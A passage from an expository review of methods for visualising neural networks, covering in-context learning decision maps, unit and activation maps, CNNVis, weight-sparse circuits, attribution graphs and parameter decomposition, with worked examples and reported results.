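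Adding a little noise to the wine data revealed other differences between networks. Some networks put all the training wines exactly at the correct corners, but slightly altered wines appeared along the lines from the corners to the centre. Regularisation, which here discourages large weights, kept most of the altered wines near the right corners. Duch compared two networks that each made one training error. When he altered the data slightly, one network tended to confuse the second and third varieties, and the other tended to confuse the first and second. *Coloring black boxes* suggests choosing between such networks according to which mistake would be more serious.

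These plots show what the network outputs for each data point, but not where the point is in the input space. In the example network, (1, 1) and (2, −1) would appear in the same place, because both have an output of 0.5. A point's distance from the middle of the plot also doesn't measure its distance from the decision boundary. If a sigmoid converts o to a probability, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.62. Multiplying the output's weight and bias by 10 raises this probability to 0.99 without moving the boundary.

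### Language models with examples in the prompt

A language model can act as a classifier if its prompt contains examples with labels, followed by a new input without one. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, mapped the decision regions of seven models in this way. Each example was a pair of numbers, written as text, with one of two labels. The procedure was:

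1. Put the labelled examples in the prompt, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Lay a grid of 50 by 50 points over the range of the examples.
3. Add one grid point to the prompt and record which label the model predicts.
4. Repeat for all 2,500 points and colour each one by its label.

The map has only two dimensions because the task uses two numbers. It shows the combined effect of the model and a particular prompt. With different examples in the prompt, the same weights can produce a completely different map.

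All the models, including GPT-4o, the most capable one tested, produced fragmented regions with rough edges, even when given 128 examples of two classes that a straight line could separate. Standard classifiers drew smooth boundaries for the same task. Larger models were usually more accurate but did not have smoother boundaries. Adding examples improved accuracy but did not remove the fragments. A model can therefore score well on 100 test points while small changes to an input still switch its answer back and forth.

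Details that should not matter also changed the maps. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same 32 examples in five different orders and got five different maps. Swapping the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar" also changed predictions. When they reduced the precision of Llama-2-7B's weights from 8 bits to 4, the predicted class changed mainly where the model had been least certain. Because of limited computing power, they used 8-bit weights for all their maps of downloadable models, so even the standard maps may differ from those of the full-precision models.

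Some of the fragmentation may come from writing the inputs as text. Two numbers can be close in value but have different digits, so the model may not represent neighbouring points on the grid similarly. Zhao and colleagues' training experiments fit this explanation but do not establish it. They trained Llama models on 1,000 classification tasks with straight, circular or crescent-shaped boundaries. Training the layer that converts the text into numbers, or the attention layers, made the boundaries on new tasks smoother. Training only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction, helped less. Boundaries also became smoother when they replaced the text with the numerical values and trained a new input layer to read them. However, training Llama-3-8B directly on 128 examples from a single task left its boundary rough.

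The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the maps may not describe language models in general. The method needs only the model's answers, so it is easy to repeat with a newer model. Asking for each answer more than once would help show which isolated specks in a map are stable decision regions, since some could be chance variation if the model's words are sampled partly at random.

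## Showing the structure of a whole network

A decision map shows what a network does with its inputs but doesn't show the units inside it. Someone studying the network as a mechanism would prefer a single view of what its parts do and how they connect. TensorFlow Playground gives this view for small networks, but a language model such as GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands of units, too many to show this way.

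A visualisation of a large network has to leave most of it out. It can merge units that behave alike, or show only what is active for one input. Researchers can also train the network to have fewer connections, so there is less to draw.

### Placing units by their behaviour

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, drew maps in which each point is a unit and nearby units respond alike:

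1. Run the network on 2,000 test images and record the output of every unit in one layer.
2. For each pair of units, compute the correlation r between their outputs, and take 1 − |r| as the distance between them.
3. Place the units on a plane by multidimensional scaling, which matches the distances on the page to the computed ones as closely as it can.
4. Colour each unit by the class that it best separates from the others.

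In a convolutional network for classifying MNIST digits, the units that best separated 8s from other digits were scattered across the map before training and close together afterwards. In a network for SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, nearly all the units fell into groups by class, although the layout used no class labels.

The three hidden units of the example network show what such a map can distort. For the four inputs tabulated in the first section, the distances are:

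| Units | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| a and c | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| b and c | −0.12 | 0.88 |

No drawing can show all three distances correctly. If a is drawn 0.31 from b and 0.20 from c, then b and c can be at most 0.51 apart, which is less than the distance the formula gives. The distances also show little about how the units are connected, because a and b both feed c with a weight of 1, yet a is close to c and b is far away. One of a and b tends to be weak when the other is strong, but they are still fairly close because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation.

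Rauber and colleagues also mapped the images using t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, so that images producing similar outputs in a layer tended to appear close together. The SVHN map had two clusters for each digit, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. This suggested that the network was representing a difference that did not matter for recognising digits. When they trained new networks on images reduced to their edges, accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for a fully connected network and by 0.65 for a convolutional one. Because they filtered every image, the filter could not have revealed the class, as it might have in Watkin and colleagues' later experiment.

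The two kinds of map are more useful together. The map of units linked one unit to the digit 3. Colouring the map of images by that unit's output showed that the unit responded mainly to 3s on light backgrounds, and also to a 5 that looked like a 3 on a light background.

A map of images can look tidy even if the network has learned nothing. Rauber and colleagues measured what share of each image's six nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same class. For MNIST, the average was 89% for the raw pixels, 84% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network and 98% after training. The digits were already easy to tell apart from their pixels, and the untrained network's random weights preserved most of that separation. Outliers on a t-SNE map can also appear or disappear with a different random start, so Rauber and colleagues recommend checking each part of a map with a measure of projection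 quality before interpreting it.

### Grouping units and bundling their connections

Liu, Shi and colleagues, in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the connections in the picture. Their program, CNNVis, draws a graph of clusters instead of units:

1. It divides the layers into groups at the pooling layers and shows one layer from each group, which the user can expand.
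2. For every unit, it averages the output over the training images of each class. Ten classes give a list of ten numbers.
3. It clusters units with similar lists and fills a rectangle for each cluster with the image patches that most activate its units.
4. For each pair of connected clusters, it averages the positive weights and the negative weights separately, so that they do not cancel.
5. It bundles strong connections of similar strength into shared curves, green for positive and red for negative, and hides weak connections unless the user asks for them.

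In one case study, an expert used CNNVis to find out why a network with 20 convolutional layers misclassified 14.8% of CIFAR-10 test images when a version with 10 misclassified only 11.3%. In the deeper network, nearly all the curves in several consecutive layers were green, which indicates positive weights. The inputs to these layers are never negative, so positive weights produce mostly positive pre-activations, which ReLU passes on unchanged. Together the layers compute something close to a single affine function, so most of them are redundant. This diagnosis is plausible, but a deeper network can also do worse because it is harder to train.

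Averaging by class can group units that respond to different things. The inputs (2, −2), (2, 2) and (−2, 2) from the previous section all belong to class 1 in the example network, and (−1, −1) belongs to class 0. Over these inputs, a and b both average 1.33 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, so CNNVis would put them in the same cluster, although a responds only to x₁ and b only to x₂. CNNVis could likewise group a unit for light 3s with a unit for dark 3s in an SVHN network. Users can move a misplaced unit to another cluster, but they have to notice it first.

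### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped combinations of units, on the grounds that a network rarely uses a unit alone. They made an atlas of one layer of GoogLeNet as follows:

1. Run the network on a million training images. From each image, take the outputs of all the layer's channels at one random position, which gives a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
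2. Project the million lists to a plane with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average by feature visualisation, and label it with the class that it supports most.

Across the atlas of a middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, and then to bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water appear separately in this atlas, and both support the class "sandbar", while the atlas of a later layer combines them in a single image.

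Carter and colleagues used the atlases to predict mistakes. One combination that supported "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class they wanted to disrupt. The patches switched the answer to the intended class in about two images out of five, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and patch size for each image. They had picked the patches by hand, but the test shows that people can learn something true about a network from an atlas and apply it to other images.

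Averaging the outputs in a cell can be misleading. In the network that computes |x₁| as max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), the inputs 1 and −1 give the hidden outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both outputs fell in the same cell, their average would be (0.5, 0.5), which no input can produce because the two units are never both active. Smaller cells make this less likely but leave more images to look at.

The atlas doesn't show connections either. UMAP lays out each layer separately, so related combinations appear in unrelated places in different layers, and a reader cannot trace the sandbar image back to the sand and water that contribute to it. Carter and colleagues add that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

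### Training a network to have readable wiring

Researchers can make a diagram of a network easier to read by simplifying the network itself. One way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, training shrinks connections that contribute little. If each unit also has a position on the page, the penalty can multiply each absolute weight by the length of the connection on the page. Training then favours short connections, and units that work together can form visible modules.

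Such penalties also make weight diagrams less ambiguous, because they limit how freely units can be rescaled. For instance, rescaling unit a by a factor of 10 raises the sum of its incoming and outgoing weights from 2 to 10.1, so training would undo the change.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead strictly limited the number of connections. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

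They then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning a unit or one of the channels through which the layers exchange information. Switching a node off fixed its activity at its average over the training text. A training procedure then adjusted the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

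The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. One unit detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The main components have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit.

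A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, the six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

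Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of parameters stays fixed, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes this as a challenge.

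Two approaches bring the method closer to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from already trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and removes more than 99.5% of their attention connections without harming performance on the original training data. The resulting circuits have up to a hundred times fewer connections. This second approach makes only attention sparse, so the other layers are as hard to draw as before.

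### Whether a small circuit is the right one

A circuit can do a task well without showing how the full model does it. Suppose someone prunes the example network using only inputs where x₂ is negative. Unit b is always off for these inputs, so pruning removes it and leaves the path from x₁ through a and c to the output. This circuit makes no errors on those inputs, but it puts (−3, 2) in class 0, while the full network puts it in class 1.

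Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found the same problem in sparse language models. One task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders in the pruning data, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of these produced circuits that used the second name, which failed when the genders matched.

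Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model.

These results count against the pruning method but not against sparse training. Drori's models had only two layers. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average values, whereas Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

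In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time instead of pruning. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program describing those places. The description counted as correct if it covered no more than half the text, restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions were correct on one new piece of text and, in a stricter test, on ten.

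| Model | Weights | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights still have no reliable description. Results are better for the most important weights, about a quarter of which passed the strict test in the sparse models. Even then, the reader learns from the description when a weight matters but still has to work out what it does.

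### Drawing what is active for one input

Attribution graphs work on ordinary dense models and show only the parts involved in one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic for language models. The method has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers (the fully connected layers between the attention layers). It consists of features, each of which reads the model's state at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer and later ones. Training favours using few features at a time.
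2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, add the difference between the true and imitated outputs as fixed error terms. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they have for this prompt. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. The strength of the edge from one node to another is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight between them.
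5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The weight between two features adds up the effects along all the direct routes from one to the other, much as expanded weights do. Because everything else is frozen, these effects are linear, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation.

The example network needs no transcoder, so its own units can serve as the features. These are the edges for two of its inputs:

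| Edge | Input (2, −1) | Input (−3, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → a | 2 | |
| a → c | 2 | |
| x₂ → b | | 1.2 |
| b → c | | 1.2 |
| c → o | 1 | 0.2 |

Adding c's bias of −1 to its incoming edge gives the right pre-activation in both cases, 1 and 0.2. Each graph is correct for its own input, but neither shows that both a and b feed c. For the input (0.5, 0.25), c is off and does not appear, so the graph cannot show that the output is low because c stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same limitation in their graphs, which omit features that other features have suppressed, even when the suppression explains the answer.

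One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path uses the last digits of the two numbers to compute the last digit of the sum, 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the results combine to give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activity of selected features in the original model. Doing this to the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if separate paths handle the size and the last digit. Doing it to the features for the final 9 changed the answer to 91, which the graph explains less neatly.

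A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore grouped related features by hand before drawing the simple diagrams in their paper. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and describes each group. It also uses the model's own units in place of a transcoder's features, so its graphs have no error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

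### How much an attribution graph leaves unexplained

Without the error terms, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts. This test left out prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, where it was at least 80% confident.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only along paths without error nodes.

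If a path has three steps and 10% of the influence at each step comes from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73. Longer paths lower the replacement score further, so features that span several layers help by shortening paths. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost the same on completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. The best method in *Cross-Layer TopK* scored 0.902 on completeness and 0.617 on replacement over 100 prompts.

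Pruning makes the graph even less complete. For a prompt about an acronym, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

A high score shows only that the features account for most of the influence in the corrected replacement model, which might work differently from the original. Interventions on the original model can check directly whether it does. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature from the original and measured the effect on others, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. Changes had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Their tests of individual graphs were generous, because they kept the attention patterns frozen and usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

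Freezing attention can leave the most important step out of an attribution graph. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later contains the word "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows that "Sally" in the output came from "Sally" in the text, but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds these explanations to the graph. According to Gao and colleagues, the explanations are usually still not simple, because a single attention pattern can be spread over many heads.

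Graphs can also fail to explain a model's response to an unusual prompt. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

### From one prompt to the whole model

The weights between features do not depend on the prompt, so in principle a single graph could show all of them. In practice, many of the largest weights join features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter these out by multiplying the weight from feature i to feature j by

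average of (aᵢ × aⱼ) / average of aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two features' activities over a large collection of text. If the features are never active together, the product is zero and the connection disappears. Many more of the remaining connections made sense. But if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, they are never active together either, so the filter also removes the strongest inhibitory connections.

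Restricting the graph to one subject worked better. For sums of two numbers below 100, most connections between features were easy to interpret, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

Parameter decomposition also aims at a description that holds for all inputs, but starts from the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler parts and tries to use as few parts as possible for each input. For example:

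| Original weights | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

A Hinton diagram of the original weight matrix has four squares and no obvious pattern. The matrix can be split into two parts that are easier to interpret. The output of the first depends only on the sum of the two inputs, and the output of the second depends only on their difference, so the second has no effect when the inputs are equal. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, learn such parts by training.

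There is still too little evidence from language models to treat parameter decomposition as an established way of drawing them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim warn that the parts a method finds may reflect its training objective instead of the model's computation. In a comment on Drori's article, a researcher working on these methods reported that pruned graphs built from the parts had problems like those Drori found. Someone who can choose which of many nodes to remove can pick ones whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to remove, and accepting a circuit only if it works in the worst case.

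### Comparing the views

| View | Connections | Behaviour | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of units | none | which units respond alike | a sample of the data |
| CNNVis | averages between clusters | class averages and image patches | the training data |
| Activation atlas | none | common combinations of units | a sample of the data |
| Weight-sparse circuit | all those in the circuit | roles that a person works out | one task |
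| Attribution graph | influences in the replacement model | active features | one prompt |
| Parameter decomposition | parts of the weight matrices | when each part is needed | all inputs, in principle |

Setting the weight from b to c to zero in the example network shows how much these differences matter. This change stops x₂ from affecting the output, but the attribution graph for (2, −1) stays the same because b is off there. If CNNVis has put a and b in one cluster, its curve to c does not change either, because the average of the positive weights is still 1. On the map of units, cutting the connection reduces the distance between b and c from 0.88 to 0.29 for the same four inputs. The attribution graph for (−3, 1.2) does show the change, because its only path from the input to the output disappears.
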